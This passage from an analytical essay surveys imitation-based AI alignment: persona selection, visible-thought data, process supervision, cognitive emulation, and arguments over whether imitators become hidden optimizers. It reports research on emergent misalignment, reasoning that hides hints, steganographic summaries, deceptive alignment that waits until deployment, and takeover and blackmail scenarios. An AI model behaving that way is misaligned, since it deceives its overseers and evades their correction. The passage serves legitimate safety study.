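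Voting also explains why imitation can make some errors worse. Lin and colleagues ran their main test at temperature zero, where a model always picks the most likely next token. If 45% of writers say that a broken mirror brings seven years of bad luck, and the rest give many different answers, the model will give the superstitious answer every time. Voting removes mistakes that people make separately but not mistakes they share, so a model that plays chess better than the people it imitates can still repeat their misconceptions.

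The experiment also bears on the safety claim. A low temperature never favors a rare move over a common one, whereas a search for the highest score might pick a one-in-a-million action. But a whole game can still become unusual. If a system always picks a move to which the model gives a 50% probability, the resulting 40-move sequence is about a trillion times as likely as it would be at temperature 1. Weak players often make each of these moves, but none of them would play the whole game that well. Zhang and colleagues emphasized that lowering the temperature removes errors and gives no evidence that a model can find solutions beyond any human expert.

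### The persona selection model

By 2026, developers were training language models far beyond pretraining, but Marks and colleagues argued that the resulting assistants are still best understood as characters. In their "persona selection model", pretraining teaches the model to imitate many personas. Post-training, in which developers reward good answers in conversations, then refines one persona, called the Assistant. They predict that training on an example will make the Assistant more like the sort of character who would give that answer to that request.

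In 2025, researchers trained a model to write insecure code for simple programming tasks, and it began to express a desire to harm people or take over the world. The model may have inferred from the code that the Assistant was malicious. Suppose it initially assigns a 99% probability to the Assistant being well-meaning and 1% to it being malicious. Suppose also that a malicious character inserts a security flaw half the time, while a well-meaning one does so by accident once in 100 times. If the model updates by Bayes' rule, one flawed program raises the probability of malice to 34%, and a second raises it to 96%.

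The same reasoning suggests a remedy, which is to have the user explicitly ask for insecure code. A well-meaning assistant would also write it on request, so the model learns almost nothing about the Assistant's character from the example. When researchers trained models on the same code with such requests, the models didn't become broadly malicious. A model can also learn about the Assistant from plain statements. In one experiment, researchers trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an assistant called Pangolin answers in German. When they told the model to respond as Pangolin, it answered in German, although it had never seen an example of Pangolin doing so.

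Some evidence comes from inside the networks. One team found an internal pattern that strongly controlled whether a model trained on bad examples behaved maliciously. The same pattern was active when the model read quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text. Another team found that the pattern distinguishing the Assistant from other characters exists before post-training, when it seems to represent helpful, professional people. Marks and colleagues caution that researchers may find patterns left over from pretraining easier to interpret, which would make the evidence look stronger than it is.

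Assistants sometimes act as if they were human. A Claude model running a vending machine business told a customer that it would deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Other behavior seems to come from fiction about AI. When researchers started Claude Opus 4's reply with a remark about hiding its secret goal, the model wrote that the goal was making paperclips, although nobody had rewarded it for that goal. Making paperclips is a standard example in stories of AI disaster.

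The base distribution has also changed since 2015 in that it now includes imaginary machines, many of them villains, as well as people. Marks and colleagues recommend adding stories about admirable AI to the training text. They cite a 2026 experiment in which more descriptions of well-behaved AI made assistants behave better, and more descriptions of harmful AI made them behave worse.

### Behavior the persona model doesn't easily explain

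Some behavior doesn't fit any plausible character. Assistants with advanced mathematical ability have stated that 9.11 is greater than 9.9, and strings of near-gibberish can make them comply with requests they would normally refuse. Marks and colleagues compare such cases to a novel in which a scientist gets a basic fact wrong because the novelist didn't know it. On this account, the behavior results from the model portraying the Assistant badly.

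That may well be right, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because humanlike behavior supports it and unhumanlike behavior can be explained as a bad portrayal. Marks and colleagues do say that it would count against the theory if the text served some purpose other than portraying the character, as if a novelist had hidden coded messages in the dialogue.

One of their own experiments is harder to reconcile with this account. They wrote a user's message that offered Claude Sonnet 4.5 a simple probability problem if a coin landed heads, and the task of planning to poison a city's water supply if it landed tails. They then had the model continue the *user's* message at the point where the user reports the result. It wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Over 50 versions of this test, it usually favored the result that led to the task the Assistant prefers, while the pretrained model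 behind it typically gave each result about 50%. The Assistant's preferences were affecting text that the Assistant wasn't supposed to be writing. Its traits may have spread to other characters, or the model may have learned preferences of its own.

Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of an assistant's behavior its persona explains. One extreme possibility is that the model only simulates characters, and every goal belongs to a character. The opposite extreme is that the model is an alien agent that plays the Assistant for its own reasons and could stop doing so.

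An intermediate possibility is that post-training teaches the model when to switch characters. Suppose a model can play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, or Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers train it to be knowledgeable but to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to play an Alice who lies, or it could play Alice most of the time and switch to Bob when asked about those Olympics. In the second case, the system would deceive its users even though neither character lies, so checking each character's honesty would not reveal the deception.

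Personas probably explain much of a language model's behavior. The model already knows how to imitate agents with many different goals, and developers mostly train it to behave as a helpful person might, so adapting an existing persona is probably easier than learning to pursue goals from scratch. But networks that start with no human data can learn to play chess and Go at a superhuman level, so an AI doesn't need a persona to pursue a goal. With enough post-training, a language model might also learn to pursue goals that belong to no persona. Developers greatly expanded post-training during 2025, but Marks and colleagues hadn't noticed their theory getting worse at predicting behavior. They thought it might fail for AI trained on work unlike anything a person does, such as running hundreds of distant factories directly.

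## Imitating human reasoning instead of human outputs: cognitive emulation

A language model can produce a person's sentences without thinking as the person did. One response is to copy the reasoning as well as the result. MIRI tried to buy a record of human thoughts for models to learn from, and Ought wanted to train AI on the separate steps of a task. In 2023 the London startup Conjecture proposed cognitive emulation, which meant building whole systems that reason as people do.

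### Paying writers for their thoughts

In November 2021, MIRI's Visible Thoughts Project offered up to $1.2 million for a collection of text adventures annotated with their writers' thoughts (MIRI, 2021). In these games, a player types an action and a narrator describes what happens next. MIRI wanted writers to play the narrator and record what they were thinking as they decided what to write. The thoughts had to help produce the story, not explain it afterward.

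In the sample that MIRI published, the player is a new student at a magical academy who hears a shout on the way to breakfast. According to the narrator's notes, the shout came from Morven, a fire mage who has just found a zombie, and the player's roommate, Lior, recognizes Morven's voice but doesn't know about the zombie. So when the player asks about the noise, Lior only worries that Morven will set the academy on fire. Without the notes, a reader would see that Lior is nervous but not know why he is wrong.

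The plan was to train a language model in two modes. One would predict the next thought from the story so far, and the other would predict the next passage from the story and that thought. Together they give

P(passage, given the story) = sum over thoughts of P(thought, given the story) × P(passage, given the story and the thought)

Ordinary pretraining only trains a model to match the text people write, and many different ways of thinking could produce the same text. Stories annotated with the thoughts behind each passage let designers train the model to match both the thoughts and the passages that follow from them, so a model that writes human passages after inhuman thoughts gets a worse score.

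Even so, the second mode could ignore the thought whenever the story alone was enough to predict the passage. MIRI acknowledged that its method didn't constrain the model's internal workings. It hoped to edit the thoughts and see whether the story changed to match. For example, if someone edited the thought to say that Morven had burned breakfast, the zombie should disappear from the story.

The data were expensive to produce. A full story would have about 1,000 steps, each with some 250 words of thoughts and 50 words of story, and would take a skilled writer about two months. MIRI guessed that it needed around 100 stories, which would total 30 million words and take one writer 20 years. It offered $20,000 for each of the first ten stories and a total of $1 million for the next hundred.

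Nate Soares, who wrote the announcement, had little hope for safety plans that depend on readable thoughts, but he wanted evidence about whether AI could work this way. MIRI accepted its first partial story, 266 steps long, in January 2022, but it never got the data set. MIRI's *May 2024 Newsletter* (2024) announced the end of the project, explaining that machine learning had moved on and that data MIRI could have used in 2022 might no longer be worth having. MIRI had also hoped the prize would attract someone who could run such projects without much supervision, but it hadn't. The project's failure shows how hard the data were to collect, but it provides almost no evidence about whether the training would have worked.

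### Supervising the steps of a task

Ought proposed to "supervise process, not outcomes", which didn't require a record of everything a person thinks. Ought's *The spectrum* (2022) contrasts improving a system by adjusting all of it to get better final results with improving it by judging whether each part is doing a sensible job.

Suppose someone wants to know whether to take iron supplements. A system could clarify the question, search for studies, check whether each one tested similar people and used a sound method, discard those that didn't, and summarize the others. People would demonstrate these short tasks or rate the system's attempts at them, without having to wait to see whether the supplements worked.

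Supervising a system's reasoning steps instead of its results is most useful when the results arrive late or never, as with a forecast for the next 30 years. Ought also expected it to be safer, because a system that isn't rewarded for a good final score has no incentive to tamper with the measurement. But someone has to divide the task into parts that make sense separately, and the same problem had slowed work on amplification.

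Giving a system's parts sensible names doesn't ensure that they work the way a person would expect. Ought's example is MuZero, which learned Go, chess and shogi without human games or built-in rules. Its designers trained all its networks together to earn reward, so the network that seems to model how the game changes after each move doesn't have to represent anything a person would recognize as the state of the game.

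Ought saw that designers would be tempted to train every system this way. They can almost always do better on any single measure by starting with meaningful parts and then adjusting them all to raise the final score, but the parts gradually lose their meaning. Research on vision and language had already gone in this direction. Ought hoped that a well-designed system would reject changes that made it harder to understand, but admitted that this would work only if the line between meaningful and meaningless parts was fairly clear.

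It also expected most systems to be mixtures. For example, a business adviser could imitate decisions that look good to a person in advance, then use an opaque predictor of long-term results to choose among the best. This is close to a quantilizer and fails in the same way if the action the predictor ranks highest has a harm the person missed.

Ought put the approach into practice in Elicit, a research assistant for reviewing scientific literature, which became a separate company in 2023. OpenAI tried step-by-step ratings on mathematics. Its *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* reports that training on these ratings made a reward model, which scores another model's solutions, much more reliable, but that nobody knew how far the result would extend beyond mathematics. Mathematics is a favorable case because a person can often check one line of a solution without knowing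 how it ends. A January 2025 update to *Thoughts on process-based supervision* identifies the general idea with MONA, in which an overseer's approval of each action replaces later rewards.

In both cases, the overseer checks whether a step is good, not whether a person would have reached it that way. Conjecture wanted the reasoning itself to be human-like.

### Good at chess for human reasons

Conjecture's *Cognitive Emulation* (February 2023) proposes AI that would play chess well for the same reasons a good human player does. The small chess models in *Transcendence* wouldn't qualify, because nobody knew whether they chose moves for the reasons a human would.

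Conjecture used "Magic" to mean any computation that works without anyone understanding how. This includes most of modern machine learning and a good deal of human intuition. A cognitive emulation would contain as little Magic as possible, and its builders would keep track of where it was. Conjecture compared this to the programming language Rust. Rust normally prevents unsafe uses of memory but lets programmers mark sections of code as exempt, so someone looking for a memory error knows where to start.

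Such a system would consist of many limited parts. Conjecture's *An introduction to Cognitive Emulation* (July 2023) describes libraries of readable routines for human-level tasks, with language models trained for specific jobs and used sparingly. To decide whether a company should lease a warehouse, for example, one part might gather data on rents, another might estimate how much space the company needs, and a third might compare the options. A manager who disagreed with the estimate could find that step and correct it. Conjecture ruled out ever-larger general models, autonomous agents, and training a whole system on its final results.

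Imitating human reasoning promises more than copying outputs does. If the builders know how a system reaches its answers, they have some basis for predicting what it will do in untested situations. They could also check that its abilities stay within the human range, whereas learning to predict human text sets no such limit. Conjecture thought this mattered because laws and institutions are designed for people with roughly human abilities. Its test was whether an organization could replace a person with a cognitive emulation without much change in how it works. The system's failures should also be familiar. For example, it might overlook a clause when reviewing a contract, as a tired lawyer would.

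The proposal doesn't involve simulating a brain. A step can run on a neural network or on ordinary code, provided that it gives the result human reasoning would give and does nothing else unnoticed. The reasons for trusting the copy are different too:

| Approach | What it copies | Why its builders would trust it |
|---|---|---|
| Mimicry | What a person does | Its actions match the person's |
| Whole brain emulation | How one person's brain works | The copying process is faithful |
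| Cognitive emulation | How people reason | They can follow and limit each part |

A brain emulation could be completely opaque and still be safe, if the copy is accurate and the person copied is trustworthy. A cognitive emulation isn't a copy of any particular person. Conjecture expected that its builders could leave out most human emotions, values and desires, and that this would make the system easier to direct toward new tasks.

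Cognitive emulation gives up much of the original safety claim, which was that a copy of a person avoids catastrophes because the person wouldn't want to cause one. A cognitive emulation might not share that motive. Its safety would have to come from limited abilities, inspection and a careful user, and Conjecture acknowledged that a malicious or negligent user could still do enormous damage.

### Objections and replies

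Conjecture withheld most of the technical details because other developers were racing to build the most powerful AI they could, which left readers with little to evaluate. One commenter on *Cognitive Emulation* wrote that it "sounds like a wish to me, not like a research agenda". Another asked whether builders would first have to understand why people are safe, to the extent that they are. Conjecture made a more modest argument in the proposal, that people have long experience of where human reasoning works tolerably well and have built institutions to suit it. That experience helps only if the builders can tell whether a system really reasons like a person.

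One commenter objected that dividing a system into parts or having it write out its plans doesn't automatically make it interpretable. A language model could settle on an answer in some unknown way, then write a plausible argument for it. Conjecture required that parts not "leak", meaning that no hidden process should affect the result without being marked. Meeting this requirement would solve the problem, but the proposal didn't explain how to verify that a part containing a neural network meets it.

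Others doubted that human-level ability is a safe limit. People were bad at arithmetic until they had a good way to write numbers, so nobody knows what human reasoning could do with better tools. Some people are also extremely persuasive. And a builder could run thousands of copies of a human-level system at high speed. Together, the copies could do more than any one of them, which raises the same worries as a population of brain emulations.

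The hardest objection to answer may be that cognitive emulation would perform worse than other approaches. One commenter expected it to be harder to build than any other advanced AI, because earlier attempts to assemble intelligence from understandable parts had done much worse than deep learning. If so, a dangerous system would probably arrive first. Conjecture agreed that its approach was slower, and compared the difference to that between Deep Blue, a chess computer that needed a lot of specialized human work, and AlphaZero, a later program that was simpler in some ways and far stronger.

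Connor Leahy, Conjecture's chief executive, replied to similar criticism in December 2024. He said the aim was to make the standard alignment problems irrelevant, because builders could decide not to build a system whose behavior they couldn't predict. He considered the choice to build more capable but unreadable systems a political one, and thought some authority would have to stop reckless developers. This position is coherent, but it means cognitive emulation can't protect anyone unless governments also slow developers of competing systems.

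### What Conjecture built

Nearly two years after the proposal, *A Roadmap for Cognitive Software and A Humanist Future of AI* (Leahy and Alfour, 2024) described a five-phase plan with cognitive emulation as the last phase. By then Conjecture had released Tactics, an online platform for writing and running programs that call language models, and an early version of CTAC, a programming language somewhere between ordinary code and written instructions to a model.

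The next phase was to combine many small programs while keeping track of what they do. Leahy and Alfour took inspiration from Voyager, a system in which GPT-4 plays Minecraft by writing short programs and saving them for reuse in later ones. A person can read each program before it runs, watch it run, or study the record afterward. Because the code controls the player's actions, it avoids part of the problem with written explanations. However, GPT-4 still decides what code to write by a process nobody can read.

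Voyager wrote some sensible routines, such as one for crafting a chest, but it also saved a routine for catching exactly five fish safely and a second version of one for mining five pieces of coal. A large library of such routines could become very hard to follow, even if a person could understand each one.

Leahy and Alfour wrote that Conjecture had already done a fair amount of work on the last two phases, but they didn't describe a working cognitive emulation. They wanted to train a model on patterns of reasoning without facts, then add facts one at a time and see how each one affected the model, but they couldn't afford to. In April 2025, the newest articles on Conjecture's website were from December 2024, and two of them were tutorials on building simple games with Tactics. Leahy stopped leading the company in 2026 and is now US director of ControlAI, a nonprofit that works to prevent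 human extinction from superintelligence.

### Written reasoning after training on results

Meanwhile, language models had begun to produce visible thoughts without MIRI's data set. Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer, and developers train them with reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers. The chain of thought starts out human-like because the model learned from human writing. But the reinforcement learning is the kind of training Ought warned about, in which designers adjust the steps to improve the result.

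In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether such text reveals how a model reached its answer. They asked multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favored one of the options. When the hint made a model switch to the suggested answer, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint or argued for the answer without it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases on average, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%.

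More training on correct answers raised the rate at first, but it then leveled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on a harder set. The researchers also built six settings that rewarded a model for following hints to *wrong* answers. The model learned to follow the hints more than 99% of the time, but in five of the six settings it mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

These numbers confirm that readable steps need not be the cause of an answer. They probably overstate the problem for harder tasks, because a model can follow a hint without writing anything down but may need to write out a long calculation to complete it. Broader tests by OpenAI researchers, reported in *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025), were more encouraging. They found that the reasoning of most leading models was fairly, though not perfectly, useful for detecting misbehavior, and that reinforcement learning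 at the scale then in use hadn't made it much less useful.

The reasoning doesn't always stay human-like, either. In one published example from 2025, an OpenAI model considering whether to cheat on a task kept repeating "they parted illusions" between more ordinary sentences. It isn't clear what the phrase meant, if anything. A model can also hide information in normal prose. The ordinary agent in the MONA loan experiment hid applicants' nationalities in its summaries, and a person could have read every word of them without noticing.

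## Could an imitator turn into an optimizer? Six arguments and the replies

A model's written reasoning can leave out the process that produced its answer. Some alignment researchers fear that in a very capable imitator, this process could be an optimizer with its own goals, which acts like a person only while that serves those goals. They call it a mesa-optimizer, an optimizer that training produces inside a model without anyone designing it. In 2019, the researchers David Krueger and Michael Cohen argued about whether training on human behavior could produce one.

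### The exchange of 2019

Krueger's *Imitation learning considered unsafe* starts from the fact that people plan. A flexible model that favors simple explanations will probably learn the planning behind people's decisions, but not exactly. The error could be dangerous if it removes one of the limits on human planning. For example, a shop manager might plan only a month ahead when ordering stock and settle for a decent profit. A program that ordered stock to maximize profit over all future years might place similar orders on most days.

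A commenter replied that drastic acts are easy to recognize. If an imitator seized control of the AI lab and the person it imitates never does, even a simple judge could tell them apart. To catch subtler plans, the judge might have to look inside the imitator. Krueger didn't expect anyone to build imitators that pass such a test in time, and was asking what could go wrong with the inexact imitators that developers would build in the coming decades.

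In *Just Imitate Humans?*, Cohen proposed putting a group of cooperative people in a house with a computer, recording what they type in response to what they see, and training a model on the record. He hoped many fast copies of the model could prevent anyone from building dangerous AI. Cohen first thought Krueger was worried that a copy might plan as people do but toward slightly wrong goals, which Cohen considered harmless. Krueger explained that the worry was superhuman planning, because planning without limits is probably simpler to describe than planning with all of a person's limits.

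Cohen answered that the data would quickly rule this out. A Bayesian predictor gives each explanation a starting probability, then adjusts it according to how well the explanation predicts each new action. Suppose, as an invented example, that unlimited planning starts 1,024 times as probable as human-like planning because it is simpler, but gives each of the person's actions only half as much probability. The two explanations are equally probable after 10 actions, and after 30 the odds against unlimited planning are about a million to one. Cohen expected it to lose probability even faster, since an unlimited planner would try to take over the world and the people in the house don't. He agreed that a copy of a person has to contain some kind of optimizer, but said it should be as weak, lazy and cautious as people are.

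Krueger called this a very good argument, but he was thinking of a neural network, which might learn differently. The network could discover planning in a sudden "aha" moment and learn the human limits only later, so for a while it would be a dangerous planner. In ordinary pretraining this period may not matter much, because nobody acts on the model's predictions and further training can correct them. It would matter if developers stopped training too early and used the model.

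### No human has ever taken over the world

Cohen and Hutter published a fuller defense of imitation in *AI Magazine* in November 2025. Their main argument starts from two premises: no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few people who gained it would accept human extinction. An imitator that took control and then let everyone die would be unlike a person on both counts, and so easy to tell from one. Since training pushes an imitator to be hard to tell from a person, anyone who predicts this outcome has to explain carefully how the training fails.

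The conclusion covers only extinction, and doesn't rule out somebody using a faithful imitator to commit a crime or run a dictatorship.

In an online discussion of the argument, one critic objected to the first premise, saying that nobody has taken control of humanity because nobody has been able to, so we can't learn much from history about what people would do if they could. The critic added that an imitator with unprecedented power would have no examples to copy. A defender replied that a person who received $10 million would have little reason to risk it for $10 trillion. The defender also argued that people usually gain power gradually and that many imitators would exist at once, which would make it hard for one to dominate the others. The critic said it would be surprising if fewer than 10% of people wanted $10 trillion without the broad consent of others.

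The critic was fairly confident that most people wouldn't want human extinction, but thought imitators were safe mainly because they wouldn't have godlike powers. Their lack of such powers is a poor guarantee of safety if developers keep making them more capable.

This objection seriously weakens the first premise. The second premise still implies that extinction is unlikely if the copy is accurate, but an accurate copy of an ambitious person might seize power and leave everyone alive. Accuracy is also hard to check in situations no person has faced, as it was for behavioral clones and brain emulations.

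Cohen and Hutter then answer six arguments that an advanced imitator would stop behaving like a person. They rewrite each argument as a series of steps, filling gaps where the original was scattered or informal. They note that not everyone who proposed these arguments strongly endorsed them. Christiano, for instance, thinks his is only possibly correct for the AI people will actually build.

### Limits that show up in the data

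Cohen and Hutter's reply to Krueger goes further than the 2019 exchange. They argue that even very careful human work, such as agonizing for hours over the wording of a paper, looks nothing like taking over the world to make sure the paper is good, and that a system capable of taking over the world should be able to notice the difference.

People may act optimally in a few settings. To explain the whole data set, a model that treated them as unlimited optimizers in those settings would still have to treat them as people in the rest, which is more complicated than treating them as people everywhere. It is also unclear how designers could build a data set of only optimal actions, because people can't generally recognize them.

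Krueger's argument might still work if the two explanations were so similar that a network could learn the wrong one. Cohen and Hutter answer that if a small change to the network would make it fit the data better, training will probably make that change.

This reply is convincing for limits that affect everyday behavior. People are lazy and neglect the distant future all the time, so an imitator that missed this would make constant errors. The reply is weaker for limits that matter only in rare situations. *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players*, a fictional dialogue about AI between an optimist and a pessimist, describes a game-playing agent that trained on levels where a coin was always at the right-hand edge. It learned to go right, and kept doing so when the coin was elsewhere. Moving the coin in a couple of percent of the training levels was enough to fix this. Designers can't add similar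 examples of people refusing to take over a country, because they have no recordings of people who had the chance.

### Deciding what to think about

Yudkowsky's argument, from *Dreams of Friendliness* (2008), was originally about an AI that only answers questions. People often proposed such a system because they thought it wouldn't need goals. Yudkowsky replied that it would need goals to decide how to think. If someone asks you the time and you say "7:30", you may not notice yourself pursuing a goal, but you looked at a watch you had bought for this purpose, using a skill you began to learn as an infant. An AI that gives superhuman answers has to choose what information to gather, which methods to use, and how to improve its own code. Yudkowsky thought optimization this powerful would be frightening even if the AI only "wants to answer questions".

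An imitator faces similar choices. To predict how an engineer will fix a bug, it might have to decide whether to spend its next million operations studying the engineer's habits or the code. The part that decides this, the director, has the goal of making an accurate prediction, and most goals are easier to achieve with more resources. A commenter on *Alignment Implications of LLM Successes*, an earlier dialogue with the same two characters, imagined a language model that works out that it is a computer program, then exploits a flaw in its computer to read the text it is supposed to predict. A director might even take control of the people who produce the text.

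Cohen and Hutter reply that the director can only plan this if it has the right model of what its choices do. They compare two:

- **The narrow model.** A choice affects only the calculation now under way, and nothing matters after the prediction comes out.
- **The wide model.** A choice affects a physical computer on Earth, and through it the outside world.

Both models can include detailed knowledge of people, which the director needs for its predictions. They differ in whether its choices can *change* anything outside the calculation. Engineers build computers so that a calculation doesn't disturb its surroundings before it finishes, so the director has probably never seen this happen. Its experience therefore fits both models equally well:

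P(wide) / P(narrow) after training = P(wide) / P(narrow) before training

For example, if the wide model takes 20 more bits to describe and each extra bit halves its probability, it starts out about a million times less probable and stays that way. The director then has no reason to look for a flaw in the hardware, so it is unlikely to discover that its choices can affect the world.

Cohen and Hutter argue that a good imitator of people doesn't automatically get the wide model, even though it understands a lot about Earth, including its computers. A complete description of Earth would include only the choices the director actually makes. To compare alternatives, the director also has to know which memory cells to imagine changing and what to put in them. Physics doesn't supply that link between a possible choice and a place on Earth, so the wide model still needs extra bits.

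This reply seems strong for pretraining. The director's goal also ends with the prediction, so it has no use for resources that would arrive next week. But nobody knows how many extra bits the wide model needs, and the number could be small for a system that has learned a lot about computers.

The reply also depends on the director never having seen its choices affect the world. Another commenter on *Alignment Implications of LLM Successes* described a prompt that gives a scrambled password that nobody can directly unscramble and asks for the original. A good predictor could try a huge number of passwords, or pay the commenter $5 to reveal the right one. The response was that a language model must produce the next token before it can do anything else. This is true of pretraining, but a designer could build a predictor that runs programs or consults people before it answers. It would make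 better predictions, but it would also see its choices affect the world, which is evidence for the wide model.

### A planner with nothing to carry out its plans

In a January 2023 tweet that Cohen and Hutter quote, Yudkowsky argued that a system that can simulate a person doing mathematics or planning must have those abilities somewhere inside it. If so, copying people still produces a planner, which might find that controlling people is the best way to reach its goal.

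There is some evidence for the first part of this. Researchers trained small networks to add numbers the way people add hours on a clock, where 10 plus 4 is 2. *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players* recounts that a network came to predict the answers by learning a way to calculate them, which was to arrange the numbers around a circle and use trigonometry. The network also correctly answered problems that weren't in its training data.

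Cohen and Hutter accept that an imitator may contain a planner, but argue that it only has to plan as people do. People usually plan well but a bit lazily, which is different from using every available resource to reach a goal. Predicting what people do on Earth wouldn't obviously require the ability to do that.

They also think the argument skips the step between producing a plan and carrying it out. A planner takes a goal, a list of possible actions, and a model of what those actions do, and outputs a plan. Suppose an imitator simulates a manager who wants to manufacture computers and can send emails and make bank transfers. The planner produces a list of emails and transfers, but the list is only a set of values in memory. No computers get made unless something sends the emails and makes the transfers.

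Calculating a plan could be enough to carry it out if the planner were choosing what to write into its own computer's memory. But the imitator would have to give the planner that problem, and simulating a human manager doesn't involve doing so.

This is a good answer to the claim that a planner is dangerous merely because it exists. It is less reassuring when developers connect the imitator to a real email account, as they do with AI agents, because the emails would then be sent, though they would still be the ones the imitated manager was likely to send. The pessimist in *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players* also worries that powerful AI will need a general search procedure that can work toward many different goals. Imitation would supply human goals, but if further training or a mistake changed them, the same procedure could pursue the new ones.

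### An imitator that waits

Deceptive alignment means behaving well during training in order to pursue a different goal later. In 2019 Hubinger and colleagues argued that this could happen, using examples from reinforcement learning. Applied to an imitator, the argument runs as follows:

1. Training produces an optimizer inside the network, with some goal that has nothing to do with imitation.
2. The optimizer understands that it is part of a program on Earth, and that training will change it if it imitates badly.
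3. It therefore imitates well during training, which protects its goal.
4. After deployment, it stops imitating and uses its position to pursue the goal.

The network would fit the training data as well as an honest imitator, so the data couldn't be used to tell them apart. This also gets around Cohen's 2019 reply to Krueger, because the behavior of the people in the house would provide no evidence against an unlimited planner that was careful to act like them.

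The two fictional dialogues compare such a system to an alien actress, who can play a drunk while sober and whose performance doesn't reveal what she will do offstage. The pessimist adds that a con man who repays a $5 loan still can't be trusted with a larger one, because he may have repaid the first to get the second. The optimist objects that a language model is itself a model of people, not an agent that uses one to get what it wants.

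Cohen and Hutter first dispute step 2, arguing that Hubinger and colleagues assume beliefs that imitation gives an optimizer inside the network no particular reason to have. Accurate imitation depends on the current calculation, so the optimizer doesn't need to know that anything will exist after the next adjustment to its parameters. It also doesn't need to identify itself with a particular program on Earth. Game-playing programs plan very well without any representation of what they are.

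This is similar to the reply about the director and has similar limits. Human writing describes how developers train language models, so a model can learn the relevant facts. Developers also train chatbots to describe themselves as AI. This doesn't show that an optimizer inside the network applies those facts to itself, but it makes step 2 easier than it would be in a system that only copied engineers.

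Their other reply concerns step 3. The deceptive network has to contain a part that works out what a person would do, and the optimizer has to let that part's answer through every time. Cohen and Hutter point out that a rock could do the optimizer's job. The optimizer's parameters would be more useful for something else, such as recognizing exceptions, so training should gradually repurpose them. The optimizer can't do much to stop this, because it has only one safe choice during training and so can't control how training adjusts a large number of parameters.

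They compare this to a network that learns to identify the subjects of pictures and the artists of songs. If the designers stop training it on songs, it will gradually lose the ability to identify artists, because further training adjusts the shared parameters to suit pictures.

But training doesn't necessarily wear away everything it has no use for. It changes each parameter θ by

− (learning rate) × (slope of the loss with respect to θ)

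If small changes to θ don't affect the output on any training example, the slope is zero and this rule doesn't change θ. A goal that has no effect during training could therefore survive, at least in parameters that the network doesn't need for anything else. But developers often add a penalty for large parameters, which would tend to shrink unused ones. Cohen and Hutter don't claim to have proved that the optimizer would disappear, and they acknowledge that this depends partly on the network's design.

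One commenter on *Alignment Implications of LLM Successes* pointed out that language models became much more intelligent from GPT-2 to GPT-4 without seeming any more like an agent forced to predict text. The extra intelligence apparently just made them better at prediction. This isn't decisive, because an agent that hid successfully would look the same from outside. But a hidden agent would probably start out too unintelligent to hide well, and another commenter was surprised that nobody had seen one in the weaker models.

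The reply to step 3 also assumes that training rewards only imitation. If planning toward a goal earned reward, the optimizer could increase the reward in a way that a rock couldn't, and training could strengthen it.

### Simulated civilizations and fictional villains

Christiano's 2016 argument concerns an idealized predictor that considers every computer program that could have produced its data and gives shorter programs more weight. Its starting probabilities are known as the Solomonoff prior, or universal prior. As *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* explains, a very short program can describe a universe with simple laws, in which intelligent beings may evolve. These beings could realize that their behavior affects what such a predictor expects, and use this to gain influence in other universes, including ours.

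Christiano retold the argument as a story in the comments on Cohen's *Response to what does the universal prior actually look like* (2021). A civilization discovers that its physics is equivalent to a tiny computer program. It suspects that somebody is using its universe to make predictions, so it uses a small part of its resources to work out what data they would want to predict and to produce matching data. If some of that data matches the human behavior that our AI is trying to imitate, the AI will start to rely on that universe as an explanation. At a critical moment, the civilization can produce a false prediction that serves its interests.

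The beings have to guess which data to produce, but this may add little to the length of the explanation. If they try the scheme with a probability of only 1%, it adds about 7 bits.

Cohen and Hutter reply that there is always a shorter explanation. If the beings choose at random from all the data worth manipulating and happen to choose ours, a program could make the same random choice without simulating any beings. The beings also have no advantage in finding the right place on Earth to copy, since every explanation of the data has to specify that. And if beings like these really were the best explanation of an AI's data, we should believe the same about our own experiences.

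Cohen had also objected in 2021 that, although the beings can study their universe, nothing they observe shows which parts of it the program outputs as predictions. In one of his examples, the program has 80 output rules with three possible settings each, which gives about 10^38 combinations, all equally consistent with everything the beings know. Christiano answered that the beings could ignore most combinations, which would never output anything interesting, and send their data through many of the remaining channels at once.

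They didn't settle this. Christiano doubted that a short program could pick out data worth manipulating, whereas intelligent beings could work it out. Neither could calculate how many bits each explanation would need. The argument also assumes a predictor with unlimited computing power, and a real neural network can't simulate whole universes to see who evolves in them. This argument deserves much less weight than the ones about optimizers in ordinary networks.

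The remaining argument comes from a 2022 short story by Gwern Branwen, who considered the scenario plausible enough to discuss but not likely. An imitator of human text starts treating its own recent actions as part of a story about a superintelligent AI. It then continues the story the way such stories go, with the AI taking over the world.

Cohen and Hutter think an imitator is unlikely to make this mistake by itself, because its data did come from people on Earth. But someone could cause it deliberately, as with ChaosGPT, an AI agent whose user told it to destroy humanity. Even then, the imitator would be copying a human author, and no author knows how to take over the world. If you wrote a takeover story in a document connected to the internet, your villain might describe a brilliant plan, but the words you typed wouldn't carry it out.

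The first half of this reply looks weaker now that Marks and colleagues have described models that sometimes acted like fictional AI without anyone asking them to. The second half is still a reason to think extinction is unlikely, as long as the imitator can't plan much better than a human author. But a villain limited to what the author can think of might still delete files or blackmail someone.

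### Which produces which

These arguments are easier to sort out with a distinction Christiano drew in 2022 between systems that imitate because they optimize and systems that optimize because they imitate. The alien actress is the first kind, since she copies people because it helps her get something else. A system that copies a chess player is the second kind, since it looks for good moves because the player does. Real systems may mix the two, but Christiano thought the language models of the time were mostly the second kind.

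His evidence was that people could get these models to solve a hard problem much more easily by having them imitate somebody solving it than by writing a text that they could predict only by solving it. A model could often continue a worked solution, for example, but it would do badly on Yudkowsky's list of large products followed by their prime factors. If the model were fundamentally an optimizer for accurate prediction, one might expect it to use its full problem-solving ability on both tasks.

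Christiano thought more capable systems could start to optimize for reasons other than imitation. The important question was whether a dangerous optimizer would appear before AI could do superhuman work by imitation. Such work doesn't require an inhuman mind, since developers could run imitators very fast or have them copy people who already have AI assistance. He suggested starting from even odds on which would come first. Each stronger model that still optimized because it imitated would then be weak evidence that the change would come later than expected.

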